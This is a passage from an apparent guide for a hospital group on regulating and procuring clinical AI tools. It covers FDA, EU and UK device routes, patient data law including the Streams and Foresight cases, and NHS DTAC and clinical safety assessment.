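The usual way of testing an X-ray tool relies on each image having a right answer. A language model that answers a doctor's questions can receive almost any input and word its reply in many ways, so no test set covers more than a small part of what it might do. The health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, has a language model function supervised by clinicians. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface.

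On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions on how to regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the FDA already has the legal powers it would need, according to the FDA page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A supplier can't rely on the paper in an application, but it is the fullest account of what the agency is considering.

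The FDA would judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent software only gives information, such as a heart risk score. The next level directs action, for instance by telling someone to go to an emergency department. Above that is software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and then software that acts alone.

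The risk depends on both how independently the software acts and how much harm it could do. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, software that only advises on adjusting an insulin dose is still high-risk. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection ranks as lower risk than software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction doesn't make it less directive. The FDA would also count excessive caution as a harm, so a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would score badly.

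For premarket testing, the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach, modelled on the way doctors qualify through exams and supervised practice. It has two parts:

- **Benchmarking** would use standard tests without patients. They would cover safety, clinical skill, and whether performance holds up across different patients, dialects and wordings of the same question. Software that carries out tasks by itself would face extra tests, such as whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible step.
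- **Clinical confirmation** would check the device in realistic use. The options run from past patient data, through silent running and conversations with actors playing patients, to review of real cases by clinicians and a prospective study.

The FDA would test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and screen layout, so a good score for the underlying language model would not be enough. The law firm WSGR says many practical questions remain open, including how large the studies should be and what to compare the device with. It might be compared with a panel of clinicians or with the care a patient would otherwise get, which could be a long wait for a specialist. Some devices may be best tested with the clinician and the software working together.

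Many suppliers build on another company's language model and may not know how it was trained. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to refer to in their applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares the idea with drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can give the FDA its recipe without showing it to the drug company.

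The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the supplier monitored the device more closely afterwards. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks, asking independent clinicians to review samples of real outputs, or watching for declining performance. Innolitics, whose clients would save money on premarket studies, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a premarket study measures one version at one moment, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. A device regulation specialist in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) doubts that it will happen. She notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in guidance for other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to make it.

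Lenz also thinks that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely the existing duties of verification and validation under new names. Her more serious objection is that the paper doesn't explain how a supplier should define what a generative device is supposed to do, and without that definition nobody can say what counts as a pass. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA doesn't say which generative tools count as devices, or how positions on the two axes correspond to the three risk classes. The first omission matters more for the note-drafting assistant than anything in the testing proposals.

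The FDA had received more than 500 comments, with varied and conflicting advice, when RAPS's *GenAI* reported on them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to think about risk but doesn't want them to become a new classification system, because it fears that suppliers would design products around the boundaries between categories. It also objects to testing for general "competency" and would instead test each device on the tasks it is sold for. Testing by task also seems the better basis for a hospital's purchase, although it may miss what happens when a conversation strays from the task.

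Groups representing doctors and hospitals are more concerned with who answers for mistakes. They want developers held responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Opinion was similarly divided in 2025, when the FDA requested comments on monitoring AI devices after sale. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to keep to its existing rules.

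Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work (see Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). The FDA regulates products while US states license doctors, and an approach to AI regulation borrowed from medical training makes that division less clear.

Formal rules may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through decisions on individual products. Companies seem to expect the same again. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig", and that most companies are sticking to administrative tools outside device law until the FDA clarifies its requirements. The hospital group is therefore likely to be offered many more note-drafting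 assistants than authorised generative tools for diagnosis.

### The European Union: assessment by a notified body

A European supplier chooses a notified body, signs a contract with it and pays for the assessment. The notified body is usually a private company. A national authority designates and supervises it, and the designation lists the kinds of device it may assess.

For an X-ray tool in Class IIa or IIb, the notified body audits the supplier's quality management system, meaning the procedures by which the company designs, tests, releases and corrects its software. It also reviews the technical documentation. In these classes the law allows it to review only a sample of a supplier's products, but if the supplier has just one, the notified body will review that one. It reviews every Class III device individually.

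The technical documentation contains:

- the intended purpose, the risk class and the supplier's reasons for choosing that class
- a description of the software and how the supplier developed it
- the risk management file, which lists the possible harms and what the supplier has done about them
- the results of testing, including cybersecurity
- a clinical evaluation, which gathers and weighs the clinical evidence for the device
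- a plan for monitoring the device after sale.

The clinical evaluation is the part that differs most from a 510(k), which compares the tool with a predicate. The supplier has to show that the tool achieves its intended purpose and that its clinical benefits outweigh its risks. The supplier can use data from an equivalent device, but only under strict conditions, including adequate access to the other device's data, which a competitor has little reason to give. The European regulation counts outcomes related to diagnosis as clinical benefits, so an X-ray tool can qualify by finding suspected cancers accurately, and its supplier wouldn't necessarily need a trial like LungIMPACT.

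If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The supplier then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, with the notified body's four-digit number beside it. A hospital can quickly tell an independently assessed device from a self-declared one by checking for this number. The notified body continues to audit the supplier at least once a year.

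Certification by a notified body often takes more than a year from application. The body may ask several rounds of questions, and a supplier new to device law may first have to build a quality system. The time also depends on how soon a notified body with the right expertise can start.

European hospitals can see less of the evidence for AI tools than American ones can. The EU Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so the American audits would be hard to repeat for most European AI tools. A hospital would have to ask the supplier for the clinical evaluation report, and could make access to it a condition of purchase.

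### What the AI Act adds

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which came into force in 2024. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. The X-ray tool would therefore be high-risk. A Class I AI device, which its supplier certifies alone, would not be high-risk under this rule.

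Many of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and technical documentation, resemble those in device law, but it adds others that are more specific to AI. The supplier must examine its training, validation and test data for bias and show that they are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom hospitals will use the system. The system must keep logs automatically and let a person oversee it and override its output. Suppliers can keep a single set of documents for both laws, and the same notified body checks compliance with both in one procedure, provided it has shown expertise in AI.

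Hospitals that use a high-risk system must follow its instructions, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep any of its logs they control for at least six months. American device law has no equivalent, and the group would need to plan for these duties separately from anything the supplier does.

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices. Under the Act as passed in 2024, they would apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. The current consolidated text of the Act gives the date that is binding on suppliers. A purchase contract signed now could easily run past either date, so the hospitals should make the supplier responsible for meeting the requirements when they begin.

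The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the device regulations, which would also rewrite Rule 11, is not yet law. It would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annex. The Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly, though the Commission could introduce them through device law. Supporters say this would remove duplication, but requirements on training data and human oversight could come later or in weaker form. The proposal would also end the fixed five-year limit on certificates.

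### The United Kingdom: a domestic route and recognition of the EU's

A supplier can sell in Great Britain in two ways, one of which is to get the domestic UKCA mark. For any device above Class I, an approved body audits the supplier's quality system and reviews the technical file. The file must include a clinical evaluation and show that the device meets a set of essential requirements.

The other way is to rely on a CE mark. Great Britain accepts devices certified under the current EU regulation until 30 June 2030, with earlier limits for those certified under the EU's older directives. The MHRA has proposed making this recognition indefinite. A supplier that already has the CE mark doesn't need a second assessment by a British approved body. Whichever mark it uses, it must register the device with the MHRA before sale, and a supplier based abroad also needs a representative in the UK.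 Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a UKCA mark alone is not enough there.

Most international suppliers have good reason to choose the CE mark because it opens a much larger market. It also gives British hospitals a stronger check on some products, since software in Class I under Britain's older rules may be in Class IIa under Rule 11, and a notified body must then assess it before it can carry the mark. When the AI Act's duties for devices begin, British hospitals will buy products designed to meet them even though the Act doesn't apply in Great Britain.

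FDA clearance alone does not allow a supplier to sell in Great Britain. The MHRA has been preparing a wider reliance route, under which it would take account of approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia instead of repeating all the work. The route's value for AI software depends on which American decisions it covers. A premarket approval is based on evidence about the device itself, whereas a 510(k) clearance is based on a comparison with another product, which may never have been sold in Britain. If the five hospitals were in England and a supplier offered them an X-ray tool with only FDA clearance, they could not yet buy it for routine use.

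## Getting permission to use patient data

The five hospitals' permission to use patient data with a tool depends as much on their purpose as on the product. If the X-ray tool reads an image to help the patient, the legal basis is usually simple. If the supplier then keeps the image to improve its algorithm, the hospitals may need another legal basis, another contract and perhaps a committee's approval.

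### What the hospital has to settle

In any country, the people responsible for data will want to know what the software takes in, for what purpose and on what legal basis. They also need to know who controls the data, where it goes, how long it is kept, and whether the supplier may use it to train or improve the product.

The assistant picks up whatever people say in the room, including remarks about relatives who aren't there. Project teams can often limit which data they use and for how long. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a test of a language model on the records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England. The researchers worked in a secure environment and had access to coded entries, but not free-text notes, for five months.

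The purpose for using patient data has to be narrow enough for someone to tell when a new use falls outside it. For example, "drafting a note for the treating doctor to correct" is narrow enough, but "improving care" is not.

British and EU law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. A hospital would normally be the controller and its supplier a processor. A supplier that used the data for its own ends would become a controller for that use and need its own legal basis. A hospital may not be the controller of all the data its staff can see. In England, for example, each general practice is the controller of its registered patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*).

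A record of where the data goes should include who can see it. Stan (2026) reported in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* that NHS England's paperwork for the Federated Data Platform did not disclose that staff of its supplier, Palantir, could see identifiable records. In June 2026, three Palantir engineers had administrator access to one national system, and 33 engineers from various suppliers had narrower access, according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request* (2026). NHS England could probably have defended these small numbers if it had disclosed the access from the start.

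Hospitals should settle retention and training rights before they sign a contract, because a supplier can delete a stored recording but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

### The United States: HIPAA

The main American law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), whose Privacy Rule covers most hospitals, doctors and health insurers. They may use identifiable records without the patient's authorisation for treatment, payment and health care operations, such as quality improvement. Flagging X-rays for a radiologist and drafting a doctor's notes fit these categories. For payment and operations, the hospital must use only the minimum data necessary. State law can be stricter. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it.

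A supplier that handles identifiable records for a hospital is a business associate, and the hospital must have a business associate agreement with it before sharing any records. The agreement lists what the supplier may do with the records and requires it to protect them and report breaches. The supplier must also hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions, and return or destroy the records at the end of the contract where feasible. If the assistant's supplier sends transcripts to another company's language model, it needs a business associate agreement with that company too.

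With a few exceptions, a business associate may do only what the hospital could do with the records. Tuning a tool for the hospital that supplied the data can count as part of that hospital's operations. The case is weaker for improving a commercial product for other customers, so a cautious supplier would ask patients for authorisation or use de-identified data. HIPAA doesn't restrict de-identified data, but a business associate may create it only if its agreement with the hospital allows. A short clause granting that right is easy for a buyer to overlook, and it can let the supplier train on the hospital's data indefinitely.

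HIPAA allows two methods of de-identification. In the "safe harbor" method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more exact than the year and most geographic detail. It must also not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. In the second method, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. Voice prints are among the 18 identifiers, so the assistant's recordings could not meet the safe harbor standard. Its transcripts would need careful cleaning because patients mention their streets and employers.

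De-identification can also make data less useful for testing. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) used intensive care admissions from two Chicago health systems and a widely shared dataset from a Boston hospital. The researchers could train their models on earlier Chicago patients and test them on the most recent ones, which is close to how a hospital would use the models. They had to split the Boston patients between training and testing at random, because that dataset shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy.

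The researchers had approval from an institutional review board at each institution for the Chicago records, and they signed a data use agreement for the Boston data. An institutional review board is a committee that protects research participants. Federal rules generally require its review if a project is federally supported research on identifiable people or a clinical study of a device under FDA rules, and many institutions send it all their research. The rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. HIPAA separately requires patients' authorisation for research on identifiable records, unless a review board or privacy board waives it because the privacy risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impractical. A hospital that checks an authorised tool on its own patients to decide whether to keep it is usually doing quality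 improvement, which requires neither board review nor patients' authorisation.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in the EU, and the UK has its own version. A hospital needs a lawful basis for using personal data and, because health data has special protection, a further condition. For a public hospital, the basis is usually a task in the public interest and the condition is the provision of health care. Research has a separate condition with its own safeguards. Hospitals rarely rely on consent under the GDPR, partly because patients who need treatment can't easily refuse. EU member states may add their own rules for health data, so a group with hospitals in two countries could face different requirements in each.

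The hospital must complete a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, and the law gives large-scale use of health data as an example. The assessment must cover the risks and show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. The hospital must also ask its data protection officer for advice. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the regulator before going ahead. In the UK that has been the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

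The UK also has a duty of confidentiality, which comes from court decisions and applies alongside the GDPR. Someone who receives information in confidence needs a justification for passing it on. For a patient's own care, the justification is implied consent. Osborne Clarke's *Developing health apps* gives the example of a triage nurse who shares notes with the emergency doctor. Consent is implied because a patient who comes to hospital clearly wants the right team to see the notes.

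For other purposes, the hospital needs explicit consent or some other legal justification. In England and Wales, support under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows the use of identifiable records for medical purposes without consent. The Confidentiality Advisory Group reviews applications. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research approvals in the NHS, then decides on research applications, and the Health Secretary decides on the others. Applicants must show that asking patients for consent is impracticable and that de-identified data would not be enough. Section 251 support lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so the GDPR still applies. The data usually excludes patients who have registered a national data opt-out, which can make it less representative.

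Patient records are still covered by UK data protection law after a code replaces the patient's name and NHS number. ICO guidance treats such pseudonymised data as personal data, whereas American records that meet the HIPAA de-identification standard are outside the Privacy Rule.

### Research, service evaluation or routine care

The same work can need very different approvals depending on whether people call it research, service evaluation or routine care. In the UK, research seeks new knowledge that applies beyond where it was produced, service evaluation judges how a particular service performs, and routine care simply uses the tool.

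If the five hospitals run an authorised X-ray tool silently to find out whether it works on their own images, they can probably treat this as service evaluation, which their own audit and data protection staff can approve. Publishing the results does not by itself turn an evaluation into research. If the hospitals instead assign patients at random to find out whether such tools speed up cancer diagnosis, they are doing research and would need a protocol, an organisation to sponsor the study, HRA approval and usually the opinion of a research ethics committee. The committee has up to 60 days to give its opinion, not counting the time applicants take to answer its questions. Section 251 support would require a separate application.

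Wrongly labelling a project as research or service evaluation can take more time than either approval route. The June 2025 minutes of NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), which advises on requests for national data, include an example. Leeds Teaching Hospitals had applied to study deaths after a heart valve procedure and described the work as research. NHS England had internally assessed it as service evaluation, so nobody had sought ethical review or involved patients. The label also affected which GDPR condition applied and whether to respect patients' opt-outs. The group broadly supported the purpose but not the application, and asked to see it again at a later meeting.

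*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a language model that answers clinicians' questions from the patient's record at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a Brussels university hospital. An ethics committee there classified the project as a practice study, which allowed live use without a clinical trial protocol. Clinicians could choose whether to use the tool and remained responsible for decisions, and the team collected no data on patient outcomes. After a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, the hospital opened the tool to all its physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months.

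The classification removed only one requirement. The hospital still completed an impact assessment before the tool went live, and it notified the Belgian medicines agency of an in-house medical device. It ran the model on its own servers and limited the model's access to what the user could already open in the record. This simplified the data protection questions, but the main server cost $400,000. Griot and colleagues think smaller models could run on equipment costing under $50,000.

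Another committee might have decided differently. Users asked for possible diagnoses in a quarter of the pilot conversations, so the tool could influence decisions even though the hospital described it as non-interventional. The study also looked at whether physicians would adopt the tool, and it couldn't show whether patients benefited.

AI makes the classification harder because one activity can serve several purposes. A hospital may test a tool to decide whether to keep it, while the supplier uses the same results to build the next version. In its response to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, HRA (2026) called for greater clarity about when AI-related activities are research and which arrangements apply. The HRA has promised clearer guidance under a two-year plan. The government has accepted all 44 Commission recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's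 *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Until the guidance is published, a project team can ask its research office to confirm the classification in writing before it accesses any data.

### Streams: testing is not care

Streams is a phone app that alerts clinicians when test results suggest acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust worked on it with DeepMind, Google's AI company. According to Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law*, the trust signed an agreement on 30 September 2015, and DeepMind began processing about 1.6 million partial patient records on 18 November. The records included identifiable information on people treated over the previous five years.

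The trust said that it had shared the records on the basis of implied consent for direct care. Dame Fiona Caldicott was then the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data in England. In her letter to the Information Commissioner, *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), she pointed out that the trust had tested only a prototype on a small scale. No clinician had yet used the app to care for anyone, so implied consent for direct care did not apply.

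Caldicott's advisers also found that the trust had made too little effort to tell patients or let them object. The trust described its contract as one between a controller and a processor, but parts of the contract resembled an agreement between two controllers. The trust had also shared blood test results from GPs, which the contract did not mention, and Caldicott intended to ask whether the trust had agreements with those GPs. She thought an impact assessment at the start would have caught many of these problems.

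The trust replaced the paperwork that November, a year after processing began. A letter from its medical director, Powis (2016), encloses new services and data processing agreements dated 10 November and a privacy impact assessment dated 17 November. According to the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the trust had carried out an assessment before the ruling, but only after DeepMind already had the data. The regulator was also not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records.

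In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) lists what the trust had to do:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials
- explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with steps to keep patients informed
- commission an audit and share the results with the ICO.

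The ICO did not fine the trust, and A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that the trust could keep using the data in Streams, which clinicians were already using by then. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) conceded for DeepMind that the first agreement should have been much more detailed and that the company had been wrong not to publicise the work. The ruling led to years of corrective work for the trust. The ICO closed the case in July 2019, as Caldicott reported in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use*. A patient also sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people, but the Court of Appeal dismissed the case in December 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024).

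The trust's auditors, the law firm Linklaters, defended the original direct care argument in 2018. They reasoned that the trust was testing Streams solely to care for the same patients later, and that a breach of confidence depends on whether a reasonable clinician's conscience would be troubled. The National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, rejected both points in a letter to the Commissioner (National Data Guardian, 2018). She argued that clinicians could not rely on an app still in testing, so any help it gave to patients was secondary to the purpose of the transfer. She also argued that a breach depends on what patients would reasonably expect, citing more recent court decisions. She had no power to rule on the law, but her view is the safer one for a hospital to plan around, because the ICO had also rejected the direct care argument.

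The same argument applies to silent running, because scoring X-rays that no clinician will act on isn't part of those patients' care. Caldicott's letter notes that NHS practice also allows implied consent for local clinical audit, which could cover a check by the hospital's own staff. This is harder to argue if the supplier's engineers see identifiable images. The group could remove the identifiers first, use a sample instead of every image, or apply for section 251 support.

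### Foresight: an old approval for a new use

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. The data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The data and the model had to stay inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, and the companies that supplied the computing power could not see either.

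These controls were much tighter than those for Streams, but there was an objection to training AI on GP records that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that, after the project's publicity in May 2025, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it about the training. The committee called on NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, and RCGP (2025) publicly backed the call.

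By 5 June NHS England had paused Foresight, and its data protection office was reviewing the data sharing. The minutes of its advisory group for that day show that Foresight was one of several projects under a broader Covid research agreement. NHS England had already told the researchers not to start new projects under the agreement, and it would send the last few projects to the advisory group.

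A complaint by the campaign group medConfidential, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), alleges that neither representatives of the GP profession nor NHS England's advisory group reviewed the Foresight model itself, and that a board run by the research charity Health Data Research UK decided instead. The GP representatives had considered the broader agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, but work on Foresight began only in 2023. The complaint comes from a critic, and NHS England describes the approval process as rigorous. However, NHS England's decision to send the remaining projects to its own advisers suggests that it no longer thought the old process adequate. According to medConfidential, the advisers then declined to support most of those projects.

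The complaint also disputes that the training data had been stripped of personal information. For example, if a woman has given birth three times, the dates of those births are probably unique to her, and anyone who knew them could find the rest of her history. The secure environment makes such a search unlikely, but the data are still not anonymous.

ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that the regulator released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight in answer to an information request. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), a post written after the researchers published a paper on the model in August 2026, reported that nobody had yet submitted the project for approval and that the investigation report did not seem to be public. It also said that no results had left the secure environment before the pause. The Royal Free could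 keep using its app while it fixed the problems, but the Foresight team lost more than a year.

A hospital group could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by assuming that permission to combine the five hospitals' records for planning beds also covers training a model on them.

### An impact assessment for the note-drafting assistant

If the five hospitals were in England, the main entries might look like this before the pilot:

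| Entry | What the hospitals could write | What to ask the supplier or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recording, transcript, draft note and patient's record number | Does the assistant also read earlier notes? Can it work without the patient's name? |
| Purpose | Drafting a note for the treating clinician to correct and sign | Will anyone use the transcripts to code bills or assess staff? Each would be a new purpose |
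| Legal basis | Public task and provision of health care; implied consent for confidentiality | How will patients learn about the recording, and how can they refuse? |
| Control | Each hospital trust is a controller; the supplier is a processor | Which other companies, such as the language model's developer, receive data? |
| Location and access | UK servers; support staff see data only for a logged request | Can engineers abroad open a transcript? |
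| Retention | Supplier deletes the recording soon after the clinician signs; the signed note stays in the record | Do backups and logs follow the same timetable? |
| Training | None without a separate decision by the hospitals | What does "service improvement" in the contract allow? |

Griot and colleagues write that the Brussels tool stores no lasting data outside a session, yet its screen shows earlier conversations and the team analysed several months of them. A data protection officer would want to know where these logs were stored and who could read them.

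The hospitals then list the risks to patients, with a likelihood, a severity, a control and an owner for each. For example, a patient might disclose domestic abuse, and the assistant might put it in a note that a relative can read through the patient's online account. The doctor could pause the recording, but someone also has to decide who checks the note before it appears online. A patient might agree to the recording only because refusing feels awkward, so staff need an easy way to offer a typed note instead. The assistant might also write down something the patient never said. The GDPR requires accurate data, so this is a data protection risk as well as a clinical one, and it should also appear in the hazard log. The list should include theft of recordings too, with the supplier's security test results as evidence for the controls.

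Wirral University Teaching Hospital's *Data Protection Impact Assessments Completed 2026* (2026) shows that the hospital approved an assessment for an ambient AI note tool on 10 March and identified no high risk. The list doesn't explain how the hospital reached that view, and patients would learn more from the assessment itself.

In the United States, HIPAA requires a security risk analysis but no equivalent of the whole document. An American group could still use the same entries, particularly the last one, to check the supplier's business associate agreement. In either country, if the supplier later adds the panel that suggests diagnoses, the purpose in the second row will no longer be accurate, and the hospitals would have to revise the assessment before switching the panel on.

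## The safety and technical evidence a provider asks for

Once the five hospitals have settled what the tools may do with patient data, their specialists need evidence, mostly from the supplier, that the software is safe, secure and compatible with the hospitals' other systems. NHS England specifies much of what a supplier must provide, while hospitals in the United States have to work out for themselves most of what to request.

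### The supplier's form

An English supplier's file starts with the completed DTAC form. NHS England released a shorter version, with 25% fewer questions, on 24 February 2026 and told buyers and suppliers to stop using the old one from 6 April. Purchases already under way did not have to restart, according to techUK's *Event roundup* (2026), the technology trade association's report on a webinar with officials.

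*New NHS Digital Technology Assessment Criteria*, written by Randall, Sinclair McAusland and Trust for the law firm Burges Salmon, explains the changes to suppliers. The last column of this table lists checks that the five hospitals could make.

| Area | What changed in 2026 | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | A decision tree helps the supplier work out whether the product is a medical device and which safety standard applies | The safety case and hazard log cover the version on offer, and the X-ray tool has proof of its UKCA or CE mark |
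| Data protection | Lower-risk products skip some questions; suppliers provide their privacy notices and terms, and more detail on transfers abroad | The answers agree with the hospitals' own impact assessment |
| Technical security | Suppliers confirm that they meet the government's Software Security Code of Practice; administrators and remote users need more than a password to log in | An outside security test covers this version, and the supplier lists the weaknesses it has not fixed |
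| Interoperability | Suppliers justify their choice of interfaces and data standards, and verify NHS numbers properly | Results appear in the systems staff already use, against the right patient |
| Usability and accessibility | Buyers no longer score this area; suppliers meet a newer web accessibility standard and consider people who need information in other formats | A radiologist can tell a clear result from a missing one |

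A completed form applies to one version of the product. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* tells providers to record the version number and to reassess anything that expires or changes in an upgrade. Providers should not write their own versions of the form, but they may ask for evidence it doesn't cover. The criteria exclude software embedded in hardware, so if an X-ray machine had the flagging tool built into its firmware, the hospitals would have to assess the tool some other way.

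A supplier that calls its product "DTAC compliant" has usually just filled in the form. Officials at the webinar said it was a misconception that DTAC is a "badge", and NHS England does not endorse any of the outside schemes that certify products against it. NHS England is exploring its own certification scheme and an online repository of completed forms, which could save suppliers from proving the same things to every hospital.

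### The security toolkit and the device questionnaire

The Data Security and Protection Toolkit is a national self-assessment of how the supplier protects data as an organisation, whereas the security part of DTAC covers the product. The Pre-Acquisition Questionnaire is only for medical devices. The supplier fills it in before the purchase so that hospital staff can review the device's clinical safety. The X-ray tool would need all three, and the note-drafting assistant would need only DTAC and the toolkit as long as it is not a medical device.

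NHS England shortened the DTAC form partly by removing questions that the toolkit and the questionnaire already cover, so a reviewer who reads only the form sees less than before. The reviewer should also check that the toolkit entry is current and in the name of the company that will hold the data, which may be a subcontractor.

Randall and colleagues cite the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, as an example of the harm an attack on a supplier can do. It disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, and they note a link to one patient's death. It makes sense for hospitals to read the full report of the latest penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the product, not just a certificate that it passed. The report should give the date, the version and the parts of the system the testers tried to reach. For the assistant, those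 parts should include the connection to the company that runs the language model.

### Whether the tool works, and on whom

None of the five DTAC areas covers how accurately a tool reads X-rays, so the hospitals have to request that evidence separately. They can start by comparing the tool's intended purpose with how they plan to use it. If the supplier tested the tool on outpatients standing upright, the results may not hold for emergency patients X-rayed lying down with a portable machine.

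The hospitals next need the validation results by site, make of machine and patient group, with the number of cases behind each figure. For example, if the tool flagged 27 of 30 cancers in women over 80, the supplier could report 90% sensitivity for that group, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. If the tool had flagged 270 of 300, the range would be 86% to 93%.

Accuracy figures can also mislead if the test images contain far more disease than the hospital sees. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and one chest X-ray in 100 is suspicious. Out of 10,000 X-rays, the tool flags 90 of the 100 suspicious ones and 990 clear ones, so about one flag in 12 is correct. If the supplier tested the same tool on a collection in which half the images were suspicious, it could truthfully report that nine flags in ten were correct.

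The assistant needs a different test. The supplier should report how often the draft notes leave out something important or include something nobody said, and who judged the notes. It should report results separately by specialty and accent, and for consultations with an interpreter.

### The two clinical safety standards

DCB0129 covers the supplier's product and DCB0160 covers the provider's use of it, but the work is much the same under both. The team writes a plan, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, adds controls and estimates the risk again. It then writes a safety case report arguing that the system is acceptably safe. A supplier can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each organisation that deploys the product needs its own assessment.

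A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, oversees the process on each side. The officer's tasks, listed in NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, include hazard workshops and judging the evidence that safety controls work. The officer normally only recommends whether to go live, and a senior manager accepts the remaining risk. At RDaSH, a mental health and community trust in northern England, that manager is the chief executive or the director of health informatics. TEWV's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), from another mental health trust, rules out giving the officer delivery targets that could conflict with objective advice.

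The 2026 DTAC form no longer requires the supplier's safety officer to have taken NHS Digital's training, because that requirement had created bottlenecks. Reviewers now have more reason to ask about the officer's registration and experience.

It is not always clear which systems the standards cover. TEWV leaves out systems that don't directly affect the care of individual patients. NHS Digital's later guidance refers to products that influence direct care in real time or close to it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues point out in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that the original specification contains no such limit. A platform that combines the five hospitals' records to plan beds could be in or out of scope depending on which text the hospitals follow.

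### One hazard from workshop to live use

Suppose the hospitals hold a hazard workshop for the X-ray tool. A radiologist says that at night she reads unflagged images last. The manager of the image archive adds that some images are never analysed, because of a network fault or a file the tool can't open. The tool leaves clear images unmarked, so the radiologist can't tell them from images it never analysed.

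The team records the hazard that staff take the missing flag for a normal result and a patient with lung cancer is diagnosed late. One control already exists, since a qualified person still has to evaluate every image. But that review may happen days later, and a tired reader may look less carefully at an image that the tool seems to have cleared.

The team can score the hazard with the matrix in NHS Digital and PRSB's *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), which concerned a standard for children's health records. NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses the same matrix.

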